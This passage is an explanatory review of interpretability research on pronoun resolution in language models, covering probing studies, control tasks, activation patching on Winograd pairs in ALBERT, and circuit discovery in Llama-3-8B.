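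The last layer may also be a poor one to probe, because its vectors are used to predict the next word. A probe could do better with vectors from the middle of the network, so 75.9% isn't an upper limit on what the transformer encodes.

### How much of this is agreement

The noun phrases the probe picked usually matched the pronoun in number. They were singular for 98.7% of singular pronouns and plural for 72.5% of plural pronouns. When the probe picked a singular noun phrase for a plural pronoun, it was still right about half the time, since "they" can refer to something like "the audience".

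To see what remains when agreement doesn't help, Sorodoc and colleagues sorted the test cases by whether the 60-token window contained a pronoun for some other entity, and whether that pronoun matched the target:

| Pronouns for other entities | Share of cases | LSTM | Transformer | Random pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 74.9% | 81.8% | 100% |
| At least one | 74.1% | 61.3% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
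| Same number | 37.2% | 55.7% | 65.3% | 26.6% |
| Same pronoun | 10.3% | 39.7% | 49.1% | 20.3% |
| Same gender | 4.8% | 40.9% | 48.6% | 15.7% |

The last column is the accuracy of picking one of the window's pronouns at random. The transformer's accuracy falls from 81.8% to 48.6% when there is a competitor of the same gender, so agreement explains a large part of the headline result. Such cases are rare in edited text, presumably because writers avoid them. Leaving out every case with a competing copy of the same pronoun would only raise the overall accuracy from 75.9% to about 79%, so we can learn little from the average about how the model handles two women who are both "she".

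Even in the hard cases, the probe on the transformer did more than twice as well as a random pick. Something beyond agreement must be helping, but the vectors need not encode which word the pronoun refers to. Distance could explain some of the gain, because both models favour nearby words and the random baseline ignores distance. The vectors could also encode grammatical role, which favours subjects.

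Sorodoc and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to tell whether two pronouns anywhere in a document refer to the same entity. The probe transforms both pronouns' vectors and takes the cosine between them, and training raises the cosine for pronouns that corefer and lowers it for those that don't. When they compared only pairs of the same pronoun at similar distances, the coreferring pairs were consistently more similar, so the vectors for two occurrences of "she" differ in a way that correlates with who "she" refers to. The gap in similarity was much larger for the transformer than for the LSTM.

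This result is the study's best evidence for something like reference, but a model could produce it without a marker for each person. Passages about one woman tend to be about the same events, so vectors that record the topic would be similar across her pronouns. Sorodoc and colleagues explain in much the same way how a model could learn referential information from text alone.

The effect disappears when distance is allowed to vary, because nearby pronouns for different people are more alike than distant pronouns for one person. They measured this with the silhouette coefficient, which for each pronoun is

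$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its chain and $b$ its average distance to the closest other chain, both measured between the transformed vectors. A score of 1 means perfectly separate chains, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.25 as a null result. The transformer scored 0.03. This looks like strong evidence against stable representations of entities, but I would discount it somewhat: in documents where every chain uses different pronouns, so that the word itself gives the answer, the score was still only 0.16. A measure that misses such an easy distinction could miss a subtler one as well.

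### Two spans and a yes-or-no question

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) used a simpler task called edge probing. They trained a probe to predict whether two given spans of text corefer, as "Disney" and "it" do in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand". The probe receives only the model's vectors inside the two spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from those vectors. It pools each span into one vector, joins the two and passes them through a small neural network that outputs a probability.

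The same design works for other relations between words, such as subject and verb, so Tenney and colleagues could compare coreference with syntax. They also trained probes on context-free word vectors to measure how well a probe could do from the words alone. Such a probe can learn to reject the pair "John" and "she", or to accept two copies of a rare name. Across the models they tested, context helped much more with syntactic tasks than with semantic ones. On coreference, however, the large version of BERT beat ELMo, an LSTM-based model, by 7.4 points of F1 and cut the error by more than 40%.

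These scores aren't comparable with the accuracies of Sorodoc and colleagues. The edge probe receives both mentions and judges each pair separately, so it never has to choose among candidates. The wrong pairs include any two mentions that annotators didn't link, and many of those are easy to reject.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used edge probes to find where in BERT each kind of information becomes readable. One measure is the weight a trained probe gives to each layer. Another is how much the score improves when a new probe is given access to one more layer than the last. Parts of speech came first, then syntactic structure, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference.

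That order is consistent with BERT using syntax to work out coreference, for instance by finding the subject first, but doesn't prove it, because one kind of information can appear after another without being computed from it. The tasks also differ in difficulty. "Brand" is nearly always a noun in any context, but linking "it" to "Disney" takes information from elsewhere in the sentence, which BERT can get only through attention.

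### When the probe does the work

A probe has its own trainable weights, so some of its accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned rather than from information in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. For example, "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. No language model has learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

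On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe scored slightly higher on real tags, but it can memorise almost anything. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points.

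Which layer looks best can also depend on whether probes are compared by accuracy or selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged words slightly more accurately than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Rankings of BERT's layers need the same caution, since a layer can score well partly because it makes the task easier for the probe to learn.

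Sorodoc and colleagues relied on a small training set rather than a control task. A small set gives a probe less opportunity to learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang found that this works for part-of-speech tagging but substantially lowers accuracy on the real task when the probe has to pick out another word in the sentence, which is closer to finding an antecedent. A control for pronouns could assign each pronoun a random rule so that, for example, "she" always points to the first token in the window and "it" to the last.

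*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also objects to the use of random labels. It tested a method that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, and the method scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on a control task, because the model's vectors contain word identity and the random tags depend on nothing else.

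A control also has to match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. The control probes' labels were shuffled only among states at the same position, so those probes could use position too. The real probes still did better in all 50 cases. Comparing pronouns at equal distances, as Sorodoc and colleagues did, serves a similar purpose.

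Hewitt and Liang's control can't detect a probe that uses gender instead of the antecedent's identity. Gender doesn't help predict random labels, so such a probe would score poorly on the control task and well on the real one, and would therefore appear selective. Only test cases in which the competing antecedents have the same gender and number reveal the problem.

### Encoded information that the model doesn't use

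Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers can erase what the probe reads and see whether the output changes. If a linear probe reads information along a direction $w$, they replace the vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the dot product is 10 and the squared length of $w$ is 25, so $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The dot product of $w$ and $h'$ is 0, so the probe gets no information from $h'$, while the part of $h$ perpendicular to $w$ is unchanged.

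*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear case of information that a model encodes in two places but uses in only one. The texts in the study describe objects in numbered boxes and then change the contents with instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". In CodeLlama-13B, a left-to-right model, probes could detect the jar's removal in both the vector at "jar" and the vector at the box number. Tang and colleagues erased this information at one position and one layer at a time. Erasing it at "jar" in early layers made the model list the jar again while still listing the box's other objects, but erasing it at the box number did not change whether the model listed the jar.

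The model therefore seems to mark the jar as removed regardless of the box. Tang and colleagues checked this with texts in which the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0. The hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84% of cases. Erasing the removal mark restored the hat in 66% of those cases. The probe results alone gave no reason to expect this error, because the correct pairing of object and box was readable from the model's vectors.

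As with ablation, the model may have a copy of the erased information elsewhere, and an effect may come from general damage to the model. Tang and colleagues guarded against such damage by requiring that information about the box's other objects remain intact.

Neither Sorodoc and colleagues nor the two edge-probing studies erased anything, so their results don't show whether the models use what the probes found. To run the equivalent test for pronouns, researchers would erase the direction that separates Mary from Anna at "she" and check whether the continuation changes. Researchers have also searched directly for directions that change the output in sentences with two people and two pronouns.

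### Does a model keep a running list of referents?

A model could handle pronouns by keeping an up-to-date list of everyone in the story, with their gender and latest role, and checking it at each "she". An LSTM would have to do something like this because it can use earlier words only through its memory, whereas a transformer can attend to the earlier words directly.

Tang and colleagues tested the two possibilities with their boxes. Each text has seven boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence, "Box 1 contains the". They trained two sets of probes on the hidden states at the final "the", one to predict where every object was (the global state) and the other to predict only whether each object was in the box named in that sentence (the local state). For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes on CodeLlama-13B stayed below 30% accuracy, with chance at about 12%. The local probes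 came close to 90%, with chance at about 50%. Llama 3.1 70B also showed no consistent encoding of the global state.

The 90% overstates how well the local probes work, because most objects aren't in the box and "no" is usually right. Of the objects the probes predicted to be in the box, 57% were there, and the probes found 63% of the objects in the box. For probes at the box numbers in the earlier instructions, these figures were only 13% and 29%. So a box's contents are much easier to read once there is a query about that box, which is consistent with the model gathering information when it needs it.

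If pronouns work the same way, "she" acts as the question, and the model searches the earlier text for a suitable woman when it reaches that word. That would fit the heads that attend from pronouns to antecedents. But this is only an analogy. A person's gender rarely changes during a story, while the boxes' contents change constantly. Tracking two people is also much easier than locating every object in seven boxes, so a model might be able to keep a short list of people even if it can't keep a long list of objects.

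The result also doesn't rule out a list in some other form. Linear probes at the last token can't detect a list stored non-linearly or spread across the text, with Mary's details at "Mary" and Anna's at "Anna". Probes at the final "the" did well at detecting whether the text had mentioned an object at all, so some information about the whole text does reach that token.

The models also did poorly on the task in the form that Tang and colleagues probed. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B listed a box's exact contents in 26 to 56% of cases, depending on the number of changes to that box. With two worked examples, it did so in 57 to 91% of cases. A model may encode more of the global state when examples make the task clear.

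A limited search found no study that trains probes for pronoun antecedents on models from 2025 or 2026. The direct evidence from probes comes from models released by 2019, which are tiny by current standards. In the closest recent work, Dang and colleagues looked for the antecedent in Qwen3 by patching activations.

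## Winograd sentences: tracing the deciding word through ALBERT

Patching can test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, but it requires two nearly identical sentences in which the pronoun has different antecedents, such as a Winograd pair. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul. If "successful" becomes "available", "he" refers to George. The pronoun fits both men in gender and number, and their roles in the sentence stay the same, so readers have to rely on what they know about phone calls.

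*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) uses 200 such pairs to trace how the deciding word affects the choice of antecedent inside ALBERT, a masked model closely related to BERT. ALBERT reads in both directions, so "successful" can influence the vector at the pronoun even though the pronoun comes first.

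### Winograd scores, then and now

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed these pairs in 2011 as a test that seemed to require common sense. By 2019, several transformer-based systems with extra training on such problems had passed 90% accuracy, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023) recount. Researchers then built a larger, harder set, WinoGrande, and filtered out sentences that a model could solve from the deciding word alone. The best models at the time scored between 59.4% and 79.1% on it, while people scored 94%, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language*. Yejin Choi, who led the work, concluded that the high scores on the original test were specific to that dataset.

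*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scores 81.5% on WinoGrande with no worked examples in the prompt and 85.2% on a Chinese Winograd set with five. These scores are probably well below what current models can do, because a base model hasn't had the later training that teaches it to reason in writing before it answers.

Scores also depend on wording. *WinoWhat* (2025) tests models on Winograd sentences and on paraphrases of them, and the models do worse on the paraphrases. The gap is largest for the original Winograd set, which has leaked into training data. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears on WinoGrande's test sentences, which haven't leaked.

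### Four versions of each pair

Yamakoshi and colleagues took 38 pairs from the original Winograd set and 162 from WinoGrande, and wrote four versions of each. They replaced the pronoun with a blank and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two candidates in that position.

| Version | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Context cue | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't available |
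| Context plus syntax | They tried to call George but ___ weren't successful | They tried to call George but ___ wasn't available |
| Syntax only | They tried to call George but ___ weren't ___ | They tried to call George but ___ wasn't ___ |
| Synonym control | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't accessible | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't available |

Only the context-cue version is a true Winograd pair. In the two syntax versions, the verb's grammatical number is enough to identify the antecedent. The synonym control changes the word but not the antecedent, so it shows whether a patch has an effect merely because the two words differ.

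They scored each pair in two ways. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the two sentences, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ the candidates that are correct in each. The strict score requires the model to prefer the correct candidate both times:

$$\frac{P(N_A \mid s_A)}{P(N_B \mid s_A)} > 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P(N_B \mid s_B)}{P(N_A \mid s_B)} > 1$$

The weak score requires only that the preference shift in the right direction:

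$$\frac{P(N_A \mid s_A)}{P(N_B \mid s_A)} > \frac{P(N_A \mid s_B)}{P(N_B \mid s_B)}$$

Suppose a model favours Paul over George by 4 to 1 when the deciding word is "successful" and by 1.5 to 1 when it is "available". The model passes the weak test because "available" lowers the odds of Paul, but it fails the strict test because it still prefers Paul when the answer is George.

| Model | Context cue, strict | Context cue, weak | Syntax only, strict | Syntax only, weak |
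|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 11.0% | 59.5% | 81.5% | 99.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.5% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 99.0% |
| ALBERT-large | 14.5% | 57.0% | 78.0% | 98.0% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 31.5% | 81.5% | 88.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 51.0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4, reasoning in writing | 67.3% | – | – | – |
| People | 94.1% | – | – | – |

The model scores are old. GPT-4's come from a March 2023 version, and the other models are older. DeepSeek's 81.5% happens to equal ALBERT-xxlarge's weak score, but it is calculated over single sentences. On complete pairs, its strict score would be between 63%, if every error fell in a different pair, and 81.5%, if every pair with an error had both sentences wrong.

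No participant saw both sentences of a pair, so the human score of 94.1% combines the answers of different people, about 20 for each sentence. Individual answers were correct 87% of the time, which is close to GPT-4's 82% when it reasoned in writing.

ALBERT-xxlarge's strict score of 31.5% is only modestly above the 25% of pairs that a model would pass by flipping a coin for each sentence. Most of the masked models score below 25% because they tend to prefer the same candidate in both sentences. The weak score is better evidence that ALBERT-xxlarge responds to the deciding word, since a model that ignored the word would get 50%.

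Yamakoshi and colleagues focused on ALBERT-xxlarge because it did best among the models whose internals they could examine. Its 12 layers, with 64 heads each, also share the same weights. Head 8, for example, has the same query, key and value matrices in every layer, so researchers can follow it from layer to layer. Their main results cover only pairs that ALBERT got right, by the strict measure, in both the context-cue and the syntax-only version. The degrees of freedom of their statistical tests imply 58 such pairs. The route they found therefore applies to cases ALBERT gets right, though they report similar effects for pairs that passed only the weak test.

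### Measuring a patch with the odds ratio

To trace the deciding word, Yamakoshi and colleagues patched one internal vector at a time from one sentence of a pair into the other. They measured the effect by how much the preference for the correct candidate changed:

$$E = \frac{y_{\text{pre}}}{y_{\text{post}}}, \qquad y = \frac{P(N_A \mid s_A)}{P(N_B \mid s_A)}$$

where $y_{\text{pre}}$ is the preference before the patch and $y_{\text{post}}$ the preference after it. Suppose ALBERT prefers Paul by 3 to 1 before "successful", and after the patch prefers George by 2 to 1. Then $y_{\text{pre}}$ is 3, $y_{\text{post}}$ is 1/2, and the odds ratio is 6. Its natural logarithm is about 1.79.

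An odds ratio of 1 (a logarithm of 0) means the patch had no effect. A negative logarithm means the patch strengthened the preference for the correct candidate, so the original vector had weakened that preference. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for interventions on grammatical tasks, uses the same logarithmic scale.

The upper reference point for the scale is the full difference between the two sentences. If they differ in a single token, replacing that token's vector before the first layer produces this difference, because it turns one sentence into the other. In the example, the odds could change from 3:1 for Paul to 2:1 for George, which is an odds ratio of 6, with a logarithm of 1.79. A patch elsewhere that lowers the odds for Paul from 3:1 to 1.5:1 has an odds ratio of 2, with a logarithm of 0.69, or about 39% of the full effect.

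Unlike a difference in probabilities, the odds ratio doesn't shrink when one candidate already has nearly all the probability. But it doesn't reflect the candidates' absolute probabilities. Probabilities of 0.0003 for Paul and 0.0001 for George give the same ratio, 3 to 1, as probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, although in the first case ALBERT gives almost all the probability to other words. Yamakoshi and colleagues note that this can make the measure noisy when both candidates are rare.

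### From the deciding word to the blank

They first swapped whole vectors, one position and one layer at a time. In early layers, swapping the vector at the deciding word changed the prediction greatly, as expected. The effect began to fade around layer 9, so by then ALBERT had copied much of the relevant information elsewhere. Swaps had a significant effect at the blank from layer 6, at the other words of the sentence from layer 7, and at the two candidates from layer 9.

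The "other words" are those that don't differ between the sentences and aren't candidates. Different ones matter in different sentences. In one example, the effects appeared at "tried to call" and at a comma. A comma has little meaning of its own, so ALBERT may use the comma's vector to collect information about the whole phrase. Full stops and the special tokens at the start and end of the input had no consistent effect, even though BERT-like models give such tokens a lot of attention. In the synonym control, no swap had a significant effect at any layer, which is good evidence that the other effects depend on a change of antecedent, not just a change of word.

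Next, they patched individual heads. For each head they swapped its output at a position, and separately its query, key and value vectors there. The separate swaps distinguish two ways in which a word can matter to a head. If swapping the value at "successful" changes the prediction, the head copies something relevant from that word. If swapping the key at "Paul" changes it, the head's choice of where to attend depends on what "Paul" offers for matching. These five heads illustrate the route:

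| Head | Role in the route | Vector with a reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | copies from the deciding word to neutral words | value at the deciding word, layer 6 |
| 8 | copies from the deciding word to neutral words | value at the deciding word, layer 10 |
| 45 | writes to the two candidates | output at the candidates, layer 8 |
| 53 | writes to the two candidates | output at the candidates, layer 11 |
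| 60 | attends from the blank to one candidate | key at the candidates, last layer |

In the Paul and George example, heads 8 and 11 would copy information from "successful" to words such as the comma. Heads 45 and 53 would then write information to "Paul" and "George", making the vectors at the two names differ depending on whether the sentence ends in "successful" or "available". In the last layer, head 60 would attend from the blank to one of the names. Head 60 resembles the BERT heads that attend from a mention to its antecedent, but here there is causal evidence about what directs its attention. The candidates' keys change with the deciding word, so the model makes at least part of the choice at the candidates, before head 60 attends to one from the blank.

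The reported layers don't fit this route neatly. The effect quoted for head 8 is in layer 10, after head 45 has written to the candidates in layer 8. But head 8 has the same weights in every layer, so it can act more than once, and in one example sentence it changed the comma's vector around layer 8. The route doesn't easily explain why swaps at the blank matter from layer 6, three layers before swaps at the candidates do. Some information about the deciding word must reach the blank early, without going through the candidates. The route is best read as a summary of the main flow of information over many sentences.

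Yamakoshi and colleagues also inferred the links between positions indirectly. They described a head as connecting the deciding word and the candidates if swapping the value at the deciding word had about the same effect as swapping the head's output at the candidates. They say they use such labels loosely. Path patching would test each link directly.

Swapping a head's output had a significant effect in at least one layer and position for 23 of the 64 heads. With a stricter threshold ($p < 0.001$ instead of $p < 0.05$, both corrected for the number of tests), 11 remained. The study calls this a relatively small circuit, but 23 heads are more than a third of the total. It didn't test whether these heads are enough by themselves.

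In all the masked models tested, information flowed from the deciding word to the blank, but only RoBERTa-large and the three larger versions of ALBERT also sent it to the candidates and the rest of the sentence. This detour through other words doesn't guarantee the right answer, since ALBERT-large has it but passed just 14.5% of pairs by the strict measure.

### The shorter route for agreement

When the verb alone determines the antecedent, as in "They tried to call George but ___ weren't ___", the information takes a more direct path. From about layer 7, swaps at the blank had a much larger effect than swaps at the candidates or other words. But in the context-cue version, swaps at the candidates still had a larger effect than swaps at the blank as late as layer 11.

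Head 8 is involved in both cases. In the syntax-only version of an example sentence, it mainly copied information from the verb to the blank, while in the context-cue version it also moved information to the comma. When both cues were present, the blank again had the most influence, starting at the same layer as with syntax alone. ALBERT therefore seems to use the shorter route whenever agreement is enough to identify the antecedent.

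Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that the two routes reflect two ways of finding an antecedent, one that needs world knowledge and one that doesn't. But ALBERT could do well on some syntax-only sentences without finding an antecedent. "Weren't" needs a plural subject, and "they" is a very common one, so a model could prefer "they" to "George" in the blank even without the beginning of the sentence. This wouldn't work for other pairs. In "I poured water from the bottle into the cups until the ___ were ___", agreement requires a plural noun, but the model still has to get "cups" from the earlier text. Comparing the two kinds of sentence would show whether the shorter route looks the same in both.

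### A model of the situation, or an association between words?

In psychology, a "situation model" is a reader's mental representation of what a text describes, including things it leaves unstated. Someone who reads that Paul tried to call George knows that Paul may have failed and that George may have been busy. Yamakoshi and colleagues propose that ALBERT builds something similar, and the example sentence gives this some support. To connect "successful" with Paul, a model has to combine it with "tried to call", and swaps at those words changed the prediction.

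They also raise the main objection. Given "___ was tasty", a model will rate "pie" as more likely than "boat" even without the rest of the story. If ALBERT solves Winograd pairs with such lexical shortcuts, the heads they found may encode word associations rather than any representation of the situation.

They reply that most of the pairs come from the filtered portion of WinoGrande, where the deciding word alone shouldn't be enough. They also tested a shortcut directly. They took the vectors at the deciding word and the candidates before the first layer, when each contains only the word itself, and picked the candidate whose vector was more similar to the deciding word's. This shortcut got both sentences right in 15.5% of pairs using correlation to measure similarity, and in 16.5% using distance. Of the 63 pairs that ALBERT solved, the shortcut solved 9 using correlation and 10 using distance.

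The check makes it unlikely that simple similarity between words explains the results, but it doesn't rule out associations that ALBERT computes in later layers. A stronger test would be to give ALBERT only the final clause, "___ wasn't successful", and see whether it still ranks Paul above George. Another would be to swap the names. If ALBERT then switched to George, a link between "Paul" and "successful" couldn't be the reason.

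Even if ALBERT passed both tests, that wouldn't show it has a situation model. It could have learned that "successful" usually describes whoever "tried", and apply this to any sentence containing "tried" without representing a phone call. Whether that counts as a very small situation model depends partly on the definition, and Yamakoshi and colleagues concede that a minimal one may be enough for these sentences. They present their work as preliminary, and the evidence for the route is considerably stronger than the evidence that it reflects a situation model.

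### Does solving Winograd pairs show that a model can resolve pronouns?

Levesque's test rests on the assumption that Winograd pairs are the hard cases, so a system that solves them should also handle ordinary pronouns. Porada and Cheung (2024) tested this in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* by comparing systems on both. If the assumption holds, a system that beats another on Winograd pairs should also beat it on pronouns from ordinary text.

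They used eleven datasets, six with pronouns from existing texts such as news, web forums and exams, and five with Winograd-like sentences. They gave every item the same form, a passage with one pronoun and two candidates, exactly one of which is correct. The main comparison was between Llama 3.1 70B, with 32 solved examples in its prompt, and Maverick, a smaller system trained specifically on annotated coreference chains. The results on three of the datasets show the pattern:

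| System | OntoGUM (varied texts) | PreCo (English exams) | Original Winograd set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 90% | 94% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 88% | 82% |
| Both combined | 90% | 95% | 84% |

Llama did better than Maverick on four of the five Winograd-like sets but worse on the ordinary text. The exception, KnowRef, consists of altered forum posts and so is closer to ordinary text. Training a smaller Llama model on Winograd-like sentences widened the contrast. The assumption mostly held when Llama was compared with an old rule-based system, since Llama did better on both kinds of text.

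The combined system may help explain the difference. It uses Maverick's answer if Maverick links the pronoun to an entity with more than two mentions, and Llama's answer otherwise. This works because Maverick is relatively good at pronouns that refer to the main characters of a text, while Llama is relatively good at pronouns that refer to entities mentioned only once or twice. Winograd sentences are so short that they have no main character in this sense.

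Porada and Cheung also considered whether Llama fails to use gender and number agreement, which never helps in a Winograd pair but often helps elsewhere. Stating the candidates' gender in the prompt raised accuracy only from 86% to 87% on one dataset, and stating whether they were singular or plural didn't help, so this probably isn't the explanation.

They suggest instead that the pairs suit language models because the answer can replace the pronoun. "Paul tried to call George but Paul wasn't successful" is clumsy but acceptable, and a language model can be used to compare how likely the sentence is with each name. In ordinary text, the true antecedent may be a poor replacement. After three sentences about Victoria Chen, for example, repeating her name instead of using "she" would sound unnatural.

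Yamakoshi and colleagues gave ALBERT sentences with a blank in place of the pronoun, and the model had to fill the blank with a name. The route they traced is therefore one for choosing a name to fill a blank. ALBERT may use the same attention heads when the text contains "he", but the experiment didn't test that.

Another limit is that up to 30% of the original Winograd sentences may be in the training data of Llama and other models. This leakage can't explain the conflicting rankings, though, because the same pattern appears on datasets with little or no known leakage. A more serious limit is that Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and newer models may have overtaken Maverick on ordinary text too.

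*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) places this result in a wider argument. Annotated datasets define coreference differently, for example when a phrase refers to a kind of thing rather than an individual, so some of the conflict between benchmarks may come from the definitions rather than the models. The thesis also examines whether models judge the plausibility of events consistently, an ability that Winograd sentences rely on. A model that rates "a person knits a sweater" as plausible should give compatible answers when a more general or more specific word replaces one of the nouns, but the models often didn't. Those experiments first appeared in 2021 and used RoBERTa, so they are better evidence about models of ALBERT's generation than about current ones.

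### What patching one site at a time can miss

Yamakoshi and colleagues changed one vector at a time, which they point out can lead to two errors. One comes from redundancy, as invented numbers for heads 45 and 53, which both write to the candidates, can illustrate. Suppose ALBERT prefers Paul by 3 to 1, and either head alone delivers enough information to maintain that preference. Patching just one head then has no effect, giving an odds ratio of 1, while patching both shifts the odds to 2 to 1 for George, an odds ratio of 6. Someone who patched only one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. More than 23 heads could therefore be involved.

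If ALBERT needs both heads together, patching either one has the full effect of 6, and adding the two effects on the logarithmic scale would count the same contribution twice. The study would correctly list both heads but would treat their joint effect as two separate ones.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out what single patches leave undetermined. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output, such as the logarithm of the preference for Paul, when the first component has output $u$ and the second has output $v$, and let 0 stand for a component's normal output. The effects of the two components simply add up if the following contrast is zero:

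$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

In the redundancy example, three of the four values are $\log 3$, about 1.10, and the value with both heads changed is $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, about −0.69. So $T$ is −0.69 − 1.10 − 1.10 + 1.10, or −1.79, which is as large as the full effect of the deciding word. Ordinary patching measures $Y(0,0)$ and $Y(0,v)$ but generally not the other two values. It doesn't measure $Y(u,v)$ because it never sets both components at once, and it doesn't measure $Y(u,0)$ because it lets the second component respond when it changes the first.

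How much single patches leave undetermined depends on how the components are connected. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial in the outputs of two components, and the second component's output depends linearly on the first's. The polynomial has 10 coefficients, but single patches provide only 7 independent constraints on them, however many patches the researcher runs. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints.

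Real models aren't exactly linear, so single patches carry some information about joint effects, though it's often weak. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. In 171 of them, patching both components together would have made the kind of interaction they looked for over ten times more visible (in mean square).

Interactions that would be hard to detect may still be small. Kadu and colleagues measured $T$ for pairs of heads in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, which picks out the recipient in sentences about two people. If Mary and John go shopping and John then hands someone a drink, the circuit predicts "Mary". The interaction was typically 2.62% of the second head's usual effect, though the largest single value was 17.4%. New prompts confirmed that the interactions were small. The comparison with unrelated heads was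 inconclusive, and they call the result exploratory. It is mildly reassuring for studies that rely on single patches, but it doesn't establish that the effects of ALBERT's heads add up similarly. Kadu and colleagues also held the second head's output fixed, so their tests don't cover cases in which one head changes what another copies, and the route through ALBERT consists largely of such cases.

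### A circuit in a left-to-right model

The ALBERT study identifies heads but doesn't test whether they suffice. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) tests sufficiency in Llama-3-8B, a left-to-right model, but largely without naming heads. It uses sentences from WinoBias, a set of Winograd-like pairs about people with different professions. In "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", "she" is the doctor. If the ending is "because she might like them", "she" is the nurse.

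A left-to-right model hasn't read the end of the sentence when it reaches "she", so Haklay and colleagues followed the sentence with an unfinished one, "The pronoun she refers to the". By then the model has read everything it needs, and the next word it predicts is its answer. The model has to interpret a real pronoun in the text, which removes one of the doubts about the ALBERT experiment.

WinoBias was designed to set a stereotype against the correct answer, and Llama-3-8B often follows the stereotype. In sentences like the one about the doctor, it gave the right profession in 34.5% of cases and the wrong one in 64.8%. When the two professions were swapped, so that the stereotype favoured the right answer, it was correct in 81.6%. Haklay and colleagues searched for a circuit using only prompts where the stereotype opposed the right answer and the model answered wrongly, so they were looking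 for the components behind its mistakes. These presumably overlap with the components that find the antecedent in other sentences.

Treating every connection between components at every position as a separate edge, a WinoBias prompt has about 34 million of them, far too many to patch one by one. Haklay and colleagues estimated the effect of each edge instead. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ at the same position, the estimate is

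$$g = (z_u^* - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ is the normal output of $u$, $z_u^*$ is its replacement, and $M$ is the logit of the correct profession minus that of the wrong one. The gradient $\nabla_v M$ describes how sensitive $M$ is to small changes in the input of $v$. If the replacement changes one entry of the vector by 0.2 and the gradient for that entry is 3, the edge gets an estimated effect of 0.6. The replacements were averages over 16 prompts of different types, with "he" as well as "she".

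The method's main novelty is that it scores edges separately at each position. Earlier automatic methods gave each edge one score for the whole prompt, so a head that helps the right answer at one word and hurts it at another could score near zero. Separate scores matter for heads like ALBERT's head 8, which does different things at the comma and at the blank. Since the sentences vary in length, Haklay and colleagues first divided each into matching parts, such as the first profession, the second profession and the pronoun. Divisions made by people and by another language model worked about equally well.

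To build a circuit, they started from the model's output and repeatedly added the edge with the largest estimated effect that connected to the circuit so far. Then they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages and checked on 500 prompts whether the most likely next word still matched the full model's. Position-aware circuits matched the full model with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored positions. This check partly avoids the problem with single patches because it removes all other edges at once, so the circuit's answers would change if it depended on a partner that the search had missed.

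Small circuits often gave the right profession for these prompts, which was unexpected because the full model gets every one of them wrong. As Haklay and colleagues added more edges, the wrong answers returned. They suggest that some components influence both the correct and the stereotyped answer. The choice of replacements could also contribute. Averaging over prompts with "he" and "she" blurs the pronoun's gender, which weakens the stereotype's effect, while the ending of the sentence still points to the doctor. If this explains the result, the small circuits show what Llama-3-8B can do when one misleading cue is weakened, and they may not correspond to a separate mechanism for finding antecedents.

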